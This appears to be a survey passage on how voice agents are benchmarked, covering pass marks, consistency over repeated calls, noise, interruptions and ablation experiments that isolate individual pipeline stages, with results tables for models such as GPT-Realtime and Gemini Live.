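| Score | Part | Pass mark (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final database | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | Keeps to the facts and the company's policy | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Says the right words aloud | 0.95 |
| Experience | Takes turns at the right time | 0.8 |
| Experience | Moves the conversation forward | 0.5 |
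| Experience | Keeps its turns short | 0.5 |

Suppose an agent rebooks a flight correctly and follows every policy but reads out a wrong confirmation code. Its accuracy scores might be 1.0 for the task, 1.0 for policy and 0.90 for spoken words. The mean is 0.97, but the call fails because 0.90 is below the pass mark for spoken words. Another call that scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.95 passes, although its mean is only 0.82. Failing a call for a spoken error makes sense with confirmation codes, since the caller can't tell that one digit is wrong.

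Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems: seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce speech directly, and two hybrids, which take in speech directly but use a separate synthesiser to speak. The table shows the share of calls that passed for eight of the systems, named after their language or speech model:

| System | Type | Passed accuracy | Passed experience |
|---|---|---|---|
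| GPT-5.4 | Cascade | 50.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cascade | 49.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 47% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hybrid | 43.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cascade | 40.3% | 1.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Cascade | 23.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Cascade | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Cascade | 20.5% | 27.3% |

None of the 12 systems passed both scores more than half the time, and only GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed both more than 40% of the time.

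The main results don't report what share of calls passed on both accuracy and experience. For the GPT-5.4 cascade, that share is at most 0.7%, because only 0.7% of its calls passed on experience. For GPT-Realtime-1.5, it could be anywhere from 4% to 47%. Bogavelli and colleagues scored the same calls on both measures, so they could calculate the joint rate without running more tests.

### Does better accuracy mean a worse experience?

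Among the cascades, more accurate systems tended to give a worse experience. When the three most accurate had to use a tool, they took over five seconds on average to reply. The two that gave the best experience took less than 2.7 seconds but were much less accurate.

The relationship isn't firm, though, because the correlation between accuracy and experience across the seven cascades is about −0.69, and with so few systems it would have to be about −0.75 or stronger to differ clearly from zero. The Haiku 4.5 cascade did poorly on both, so a less accurate system doesn't necessarily reply quickly. Bogavelli and colleagues also used default settings and none of the common methods for reducing delay, such as starting to speak before the full answer is ready, so a developer might improve the experience considerably without changing the language model.

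There are too few speech-to-speech models to establish a pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave a better experience than GPT-Realtime-1.5 but passed the accuracy test in only 29% of calls. GPT-Realtime-mini was the least accurate of the three and did not give the best experience.

Most of the difference in experience between cascades and speech-to-speech models comes from turn-taking. Cascades averaged 0.28 to 0.58 on turn-taking, while speech-to-speech models averaged 0.82 or 0.83, just above the pass mark. The two types scored similarly on moving the conversation forward and keeping turns short. Reporting only a difference in overall experience would hide that cascades mainly need to reply sooner.

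### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario five times. A system's overall pass rate doesn't show whether it always fails the same scenarios or fails unpredictably. For example, a consistent agent might pass 60% of scenarios every time and never pass the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance on every scenario:

| Agent | Calls passed | Scenarios passed at least once in five | Chance of passing all five |
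|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Real systems were fairly erratic. For accuracy, the median gap between the rates of passing at least once and passing all five times was 44 percentage points. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed at least once on 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five times was 28%. For the GPT-5.4 cascade, these figures were 81% and 22%.

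The real gap is probably larger, because the method overstates consistency. If a system passes four calls out of five, its estimated chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, even though it has just failed one. The gap for experience was smaller, at 24 points, partly because several cascades almost never passed and so had little room to be inconsistent.

If a system consistently fails in certain scenarios, developers could fix the problem by finding out what those scenarios have in common. Erratic failures are harder to study because the next call may succeed. Developers can't distinguish the two kinds of failure using a profile based on one call per scenario.

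### Mishearing and noisy calls

EVA-Bench also tests calls with a French accent, café noise or both. With both, the task completion rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points for the cascades and by no more than 5 for the speech-to-speech models. Noise still reduced the share of the speech-to-speech models' calls that passed on experience by 16 points. As with τ-Voice, the accent result may partly reflect the particular voice, because the French-accented calls used a different one.

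For cascades, mishearing seems to be a major cause of failed tasks. Cascades that transcribed names, codes and dates more accurately completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven. The language model also matters. Two cascades used the same speech recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. They also had different synthesisers, but how the agent sounds probably has much less effect on whether the final database is correct.

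### Real speech and changes of mind

Simulated callers don't hesitate and change their minds quite as people do. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 recordings of 12 people, including native and non-native English speakers. Most used a computer's or phone's built-in microphone. The recordings contain pauses, fillers such as "um", false starts and corrections, for example when someone asks for a flight to New York and then changes it to Boston.

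Each request needs one or more tool calls, such as finding a flight and then booking it. A system succeeds only if it uses exactly the right tools with all the right details. The cascade in the table combines Whisper for speech recognition, GPT-4o and OpenAI's synthesiser. Delay runs from the end of the request to the start of the useful part of the answer, so "let me check" doesn't count as the start.

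| System | Tasks completed | Replied | Interrupted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 13.5% | 6.89 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 19.2% | 4.25 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 92% | 14.1% | 7.26 s |
| Cascade | 45% | 100% | 33.0% | 10.12 s |
| Grok | 43% | 94% | 25.5% | 6.65 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 96% | 47.9% | 8.40 s |

Gemini Live 3.1 had the shortest average delay, but that average excludes the 22 requests to which it never replied. It replied to every easy request but only about half of the hard ones. Hard requests probably take longer, so the exclusion may make its average delay look better than it should. In 19 of the 22 cases, it used tools but said nothing. Evaluators need to check both the database and the conversation to detect that the model acted without replying to the user.

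A model can also use a tool before the user has finished speaking without interrupting. Grok used tools early in about 42% of cases but interrupted in only 25.5%. Ultravox used tools early in about 23% of cases but interrupted almost twice as often as Grok, often with a filler such as "let me check on that".

Acting early saves time only if the user doesn't change the request. Gemini Live 3.1 and GPT-Realtime both handled a clear three-part financial request correctly, but Gemini took 3.9 seconds and GPT-Realtime took 9.2. In another recording, a traveller changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini searched for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the traveller had finished speaking. An early search does little harm if the agent searches again, but booking the wrong flight could be expensive.

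Lin and colleagues conclude that corrections are difficult for every system. GPT-Realtime handled 59% of them, Gemini Live 2.5 47% and the cascade 18%. These rates match 10, 8 and 3 successes out of 17 recordings, so the difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the cascade's lower rate. In the Rome example, its speech recogniser had finalised the original destination before the correction arrived, so the language model never received "Milan".

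The recordings make the speech more realistic but, as in the live timing tests, they can't react to the agent, so a question such as "Did you say Milan?" gets no answer.

### Calls with people

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid human callers carry out the same scenario live with two unnamed agents and choose the one they prefer. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, such as booking a dental appointment, the agent also has to use tools, and the test checks whether it made the right final tool call.

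The agent that people liked most in August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting, completed 74.6% of tasks, while the highest completion rate was 94.7%. Artificial Analysis found that some conversations sounded successful even though the final action had failed. Participants' preferences therefore can't replace checking whether the task was completed.

Preference and task success correlate at about 0.40 across the 23 models with both scores on the later leaderboard, and at about 0.26 without the model that completed the fewest tasks. But a buyer may not have to choose between the two, since Gemini 3.8 Live ranks second on preference and completes 93.2% of tasks.

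Success rates also vary greatly between tests, even for the same model:

| Test | Caller | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice, April 2026 leaderboard | Simulated | 35% | 44% |
| EVA-Bench, task completion only | Simulated | 74% | 47% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3 | Recorded person | 60% | 54% |
| Speech Agent Arena | Live person | 85% | 75% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 does better in three of the four tests, but its success rate ranges from 35% to 85%. Booking a dental appointment is probably easier than applying an airline's rebooking rules, and a live caller can notice and correct a mistake. The table can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the caller, so it doesn't show that simulated callers make agents look worse than they are.

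The Arena results also feed into the speech index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in June. At launch, a third of the index came from pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, but the company has since replaced that part with preference and task success among human callers. Phonic 1 now leads at 87.1, just ahead of Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9, but the leaderboard has no timing score for it, so a buyer can't tell from the index whether the model waits through a pause.

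Paid participants following a script may behave differently from customers with a real problem. Solid published data from deployed voice agents is scarce. Doolpa repeats xAI's claim that an xAI agent uses 28 tools to handle phone sales and support for Starlink, but xAI is describing its own product.

### One caller at a time

These tests have only one caller, so, like the timing tests, they reveal little about speaker attribution. Agents in τ-Voice check the caller's identity by name or email address, not by voice. The closest τ-Voice comes to a group conversation is when the customer says "hold on" to someone else, and the agent only has to recognise that the remark isn't meant for it.

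Checking the final database would work well for a group, because it would also catch attribution errors that nobody noticed. For example, if Maya, Tom and Priya ordered a takeaway together, the test could check whether the dish without peanuts is under Maya's name.

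## Experiments that isolate one stage

When an assistant orders the wrong dish for Maya, its developer has to decide which stage to improve. The stage with the lowest score may not be at fault, because it may have received bad input, such as Maya's peanut allergy recorded under Tom's name. Fixing a stage may also leave the outcome unchanged, because a later stage still fails or the request didn't depend on the stage that was fixed.

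Researchers can give a stage perfect input, such as speaker labels made by people, and measure how much the final result improves. That improvement is the most that better earlier stages could achieve if the rest of the system stayed the same. Researchers can also remove an input, such as the video, and measure how much the result worsens. This shows how much a model relies on the input, but not whether better input would help. For example, a model that depends completely on sound may not improve with clearer audio.

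In its guide to evaluating voice agents, OpenAI recommends keeping the task and expected outcome fixed and changing only the recording, so that differences in the results reflect the voice, accent or noise. In its GPT-Live system, one model talks and another does the harder work. OpenAI advises checking separately whether the first model passed on the right request and whether the second carried it out.

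### When the lowest score is not the bottleneck

Suppose an invented assistant handles 100 requests, all of which depend on who is speaking. It identifies the speaker in 60 of them. With the right speaker it writes a suitable reply 90% of the time, and with the wrong speaker it never does, so 54 replies are suitable. Its timing is right 90% of the time, whatever happens at the other stages. The developer then reruns the requests with one stage made perfect each time:

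| Stage made perfect | Right speaker | Right timing | Suitable reply | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 54% | 49% |
| Speaker attribution | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Turn entry | 60% | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Reply writing | 60% | 90% | 60% | 54% |

Reply quality has the lowest score, but a perfect reply writer would raise joint success by only 5 points, because the system would still answer the wrong person in 40 cases. Perfect speaker labels would raise joint success by 32 points.

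In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used this method on an image-captioning system. One part lists words for what is in the image, another turns them into candidate sentences, and a third picks the best sentence. Paid workers corrected the output of one part, and the researchers reran the rest of the system and used other ratings to check whether the captions had improved. The designers had expected the word list to matter most. Correcting the word list raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 68.0%, but correcting the final choice raised it to 73.6%. The share rose to only 59.3% when workers corrected the candidate sentences, and to 86.9% when they corrected all three parts.

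Some corrections made captions worse. When workers removed a mistaken "computer" from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the sentence-writing stage gave such a bear so low a probability that it produced a caption about a person instead. A small gain from perfect input can therefore mean that the next stage can't use that input yet.

Errors at an early stage may also matter much more for some decisions than for others. *EVA-Bench* found that cascades which misheard names and codes completed far fewer tasks. But *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), which predicts the ends of turns in Turkish from the words alone, found that transcription errors made predictions only slightly worse. Its best model had an AUC of 0.783 with correct transcripts and 0.748 with automatic ones that had a word error rate of about 20%, where random guessing would give 0.5. A better speech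 recogniser might therefore help an agent complete many more tasks while barely improving its timing.

### Making every model reply

SocialOmni's joint score counts a missed opening as zero, so a low score can come from silence or from bad replies. In the revised version, Xie and colleagues separate these causes by making every model reply at all 128 proper moments to speak, whether or not it had spoken there on its own. The table leaves out the four Gemini models, which had no sound.

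| Model | Joint score | Score when made to reply | Gain | Share of lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.31 | 77.15 | 53.84 | 70% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 30.40 | 67.77 | 37.37 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 26.95 | 44.47 | 17.52 | 24% |
| OmniVinci | 27.08 | 40.82 | 13.74 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 22.53 | 36.00 | 13.47 | 17% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 2.41 | 18.36 | 15.95 | 16% |
| VITA-1.5 | 44.08 | 48.37 | 4.29 | 8% |

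GPT-4o's joint score is 76.69 points below the maximum, and making it reply recovers 53.84 of those points, so most of the loss comes from staying silent. Its replies averaged 76.50 at the moments when it chose to speak and 77.15 across all 128 moments, so it had not been choosing the easier moments.

VITA-1.5, by contrast, already spoke at most of the openings, so nearly all of its remaining loss comes from its replies. The true loss is probably larger, because human raters scored those replies far lower than the model judges did.

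Reply quality accounts for most of the lost points for every model in the table except GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking. These shares somewhat understate the effect of silence, because a score of 100 is very hard to reach with an open-ended reply.

The experiment covers only moments when speaking was right, so a prompt that simply made GPT-4o more talkative could replace missed openings with interruptions.

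### Taking away the sound or the picture

Xie and colleagues also repeated the test with part of the input missing. GPT-4o received either the transcript or the video frames, and the other models received either the sound or the video. These are the scores for replies at the same 128 moments:

| Model | Both inputs | Sound or transcript only | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.15 | 78.97 | 26.11 |
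| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 67.77 | 66.73 | 26.63 |
| VITA-1.5 | 48.37 | 51.24 | 22.14 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 44.47 | 59.51 | 18.75 |
| OmniVinci | 40.82 | 42.12 | 20.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.00 | 41.08 | 1.95 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 18.36 | 8.98 | 16.73 |

Six of the seven models did much worse without the speech, and none of those six did clearly worse without the pictures. GPT-4o wrote equally good replies from the transcript alone. This agrees with *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, which erased textual information inside models that accept speech and found that the models needed it.

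Qwen3-Omni scored 15 points higher with sound alone than with sound and video, a difference too large to be chance. With both inputs, it replied at all 128 moments, so missing replies can't explain the lower score. The related model Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored about the same either way, so the problem doesn't affect every Qwen3-Omni model. Video may interfere with how the model processes sound, or the software may present the combined input badly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

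The removals also help explain Gemini's poor scores. The four Gemini models were given frames but no sound, and when made to reply they scored between 14 and 22, roughly what most other models scored with pictures alone. Scores this low are to be expected without sound, even if the models' replies are otherwise good.

Video clearly helped only one model on the speaker questions. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking identified the right speaker and words in 47.80% of cases from sound alone and 67.65% with video as well. Qwen3-Omni improved only from 71.45% to 74.65%, and the other five models scored no higher with both inputs than with sound or a transcript alone. Qwen3-Omni's 71.45% without video suggests that many of the questions can be answered from the voices alone, perhaps because one speaker is a man and the other a woman. If so, a high speaker score is weaker evidence that a model can match voices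 to faces.

The turn-entry results are much less informative. With either input missing, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored 0%, although a model that always gave the same answer would score 36% or 64%, depending on which answer it chose. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had probably stopped giving readable answers, and unreadable ones count as wrong. Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni and OmniVinci also fell below 36%, perhaps for the same reason, so their scores don't show how much good timing depends on sound or video.

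Xie and colleagues caution against interpreting any of the removals causally. They treat the differences as effects of the interface, not as measurements of what sound and video each contribute. Removing the video changes the input's format as well as its information, and a model may handle one format better than another.

### The same task without the interruption

Researchers can also remove a difficulty rather than an input. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four voice systems on 200 conversations in which a simulated user interrupts with new information shortly after the assistant starts talking. Reviewers wrote a checklist for each conversation, and a system passes only if its response after the interruption meets every item.

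Failures took three main forms. Suppose the assistant is listing three dishes without peanuts when Maya adds that she is also vegetarian. In "contextual inertia", it agrees but still recommends chicken. In "interruption amnesia", it switches to vegetarian dishes but forgets the peanuts. In "objective displacement", it talks about vegetarian food in general and never finishes the list.

| System | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement | Other | Passed |
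|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 | 48.5% |
| GPT-Realtime | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 | 45.0% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 | 26.5% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 | 16.5% |

No system passed more than half of the conversations. Half of Nova Sonic 2's failures came from not applying the new information. Gemini Live 2.5 more often lost what came before the interruption, either an earlier requirement or the original request. A change that gave more weight to interruptions could help Nova Sonic 2 but make Gemini Live 2.5 worse.

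To test how much the interruption itself mattered, Modi and colleagues supplied the same information after the assistant had finished speaking in 48 of the conversations. Total failures across the four systems fell 40.2%, from 92 to 55. If each system attempted each conversation once, the failure rate fell from 48% to 29%. Interruptions therefore seem to cause a substantial share of the failures, though less than half.

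The benchmark's selection method may exaggerate the effect. A conversation was included only if an automatic classifier flagged a failure by one of the systems in the interrupted version. Some of those failures would disappear on a second attempt by chance, even with the interruption. Unless the researchers also reran the interrupted versions, part of the measured benefit of removing the interruption is due to chance. The selection also lowers the pass rates, so they don't show how often these systems fail after ordinary interruptions.

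The systems are also fairly old. According to Labelbox's *EchoChain* (2026) leaderboard page, the results date from March 10 and the GPT-Realtime version is from August 2025.

### Replacing speaker labels with raw recordings

Perfect input can show how much speaker attribution matters to understanding a group. Li, Lai and colleagues, in *Omni-MMSI*, a 2026 paper, use recordings of people playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, with about five players in each clip. The system has to work out whom the last speaker means by "you", or by a word such as "he" or "she". Earlier systems had received correct transcripts with a name beside each line, along with the players' positions. Li and colleagues replaced all this with raw sound and video, with these results on one of their two sets of recordings:

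| | "You", with labels | "You", raw | "He" or "she", with labels | "He" or "she", raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 60% | 90% | 83% |
| Specialised system, 2025 | 62% | 30% | 61% | 34% |
| Specialised system, 2024 | 60% | 29% | 55% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 45% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 33% | 26% | 38% | 29% |

The specialised systems lost about half their accuracy because their tools for processing raw recordings could not identify which player was speaking. They had looked better than Gemini only because someone else had already identified the speakers for them.

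Gemini has more trouble working out whom the speaker means than identifying who is speaking. Even with perfect speaker labels, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, while people got at least 80% right. The human scores may come from a small sample, since all four are consistent with 30 questions per condition. Switching to raw recordings removed the correct words and positions as well as the speaker labels, so the drop in score overstates the effect of losing the labels alone.

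Li and colleagues' own method gives the system a photograph and a short voice recording of each player. Separate tools transcribe the speech and match voices and faces to these references, and then a retrained Qwen2.5-Omni reasons about the answer. The method attributed 71% of utterances to the right player, while Gemini without references attributed 45% correctly. It averaged 43.1% accuracy on the two kinds of question, and Gemini averaged 37.7%.

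The 2025 system averaged 61.2% with labels and 31.0% without them. The new method recovers only about 12 of those 30 points, although it uses a different model. Giving Gemini the same references raised its average from 37.7% to 42.6%, about two-thirds of the way to its score with perfect labels. But Qwen2.5-Omni without retraining dropped from 27.4% to 16.0%, so extra information can hurt a model that can't use it well.

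Training the model to reason step by step also helped more when it had the references and labels, adding 3.7 points compared with only 1.5 when it had neither. Testing reasoning without them would have made it look hardly worth improving. These gains are uncertain because the percentages suggest that the test had only about 175 questions on "you" and 112 on the other pronouns.

### Which bottlenecks recur?

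Many systems handle interruptions badly, but in different ways. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model configurations at 428 points in simulated customer calls where the caller cuts in. When the caller only says something like "mm-hm", the assistant should pick up its sentence where it stopped. OpenAI's models did so 7 to 31% of the time, the Gemini 2.5 models 62 to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 models 13 to 32%. But a Gemini 2.5 model had the lowest pass rate in EchoChain, where interruptions carry new information, so a system can resume well after an "mm-hm" and still respond poorly when the caller adds something that matters.

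Difficulty understanding speech lowers the scores of some groups of models but not others. When Salimi and colleagues replaced the caller's speech with text, the results of six Gemini configurations changed by less than a point, while nine configurations of open-weight models gained about 8 points on moving the task forward and 6 on recovering from the interruption. The speech was synthetic, so noisy calls might reveal a weakness in Gemini too. In τ-Voice's separate tests of accents and noise, accents hurt xAI's agent much more than they hurt its competitors.

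Users' complaints also differ by model. *Voice Showdown*, by Gosai, Gu and colleagues, compares voice systems in real conversations. Its users blamed audio understanding for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures, and speech production for almost all of Qwen 3 Omni's. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a user who gets an irrelevant answer can't easily tell whether the system misheard the question or reasoned badly about it.

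Other tests also found that models make poor use of sound and video. Most models tested in SocialOmni gained nothing from video, and removing it hardly changed models' timing in *VideoFDB*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker* (2026) found that text-only models predicted the next speaker in recorded meetings better than people did, and that removing the earlier conversation hurt these predictions most. A model that also had sound and video did better than the text-only models at recognising whom a speaker was addressing and when the turn would change, but it remained worse than people, so it missed useful cues in the recordings.

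Speaker attribution is also a recurring problem, since every system in Omni-MMSI did worse without the labels. Other bottlenecks are much more specific. GPT-4o's silence reflects its turn-taking under one prompt, Gemini's missing sound came from a relay, and the model most closely related to Qwen3-Omni didn't have the same trouble with video. In such cases, developers should check the prompt and the interface before retraining the model.

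Fixing a correctly identified bottleneck can make another stage worse. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that raising GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its score on spoken reasoning questions from 71.8% to 96.6%, but also increased the time it took to produce audio from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. After such a change, a developer would need to measure joint success again, because slow replies could now be the bottleneck.
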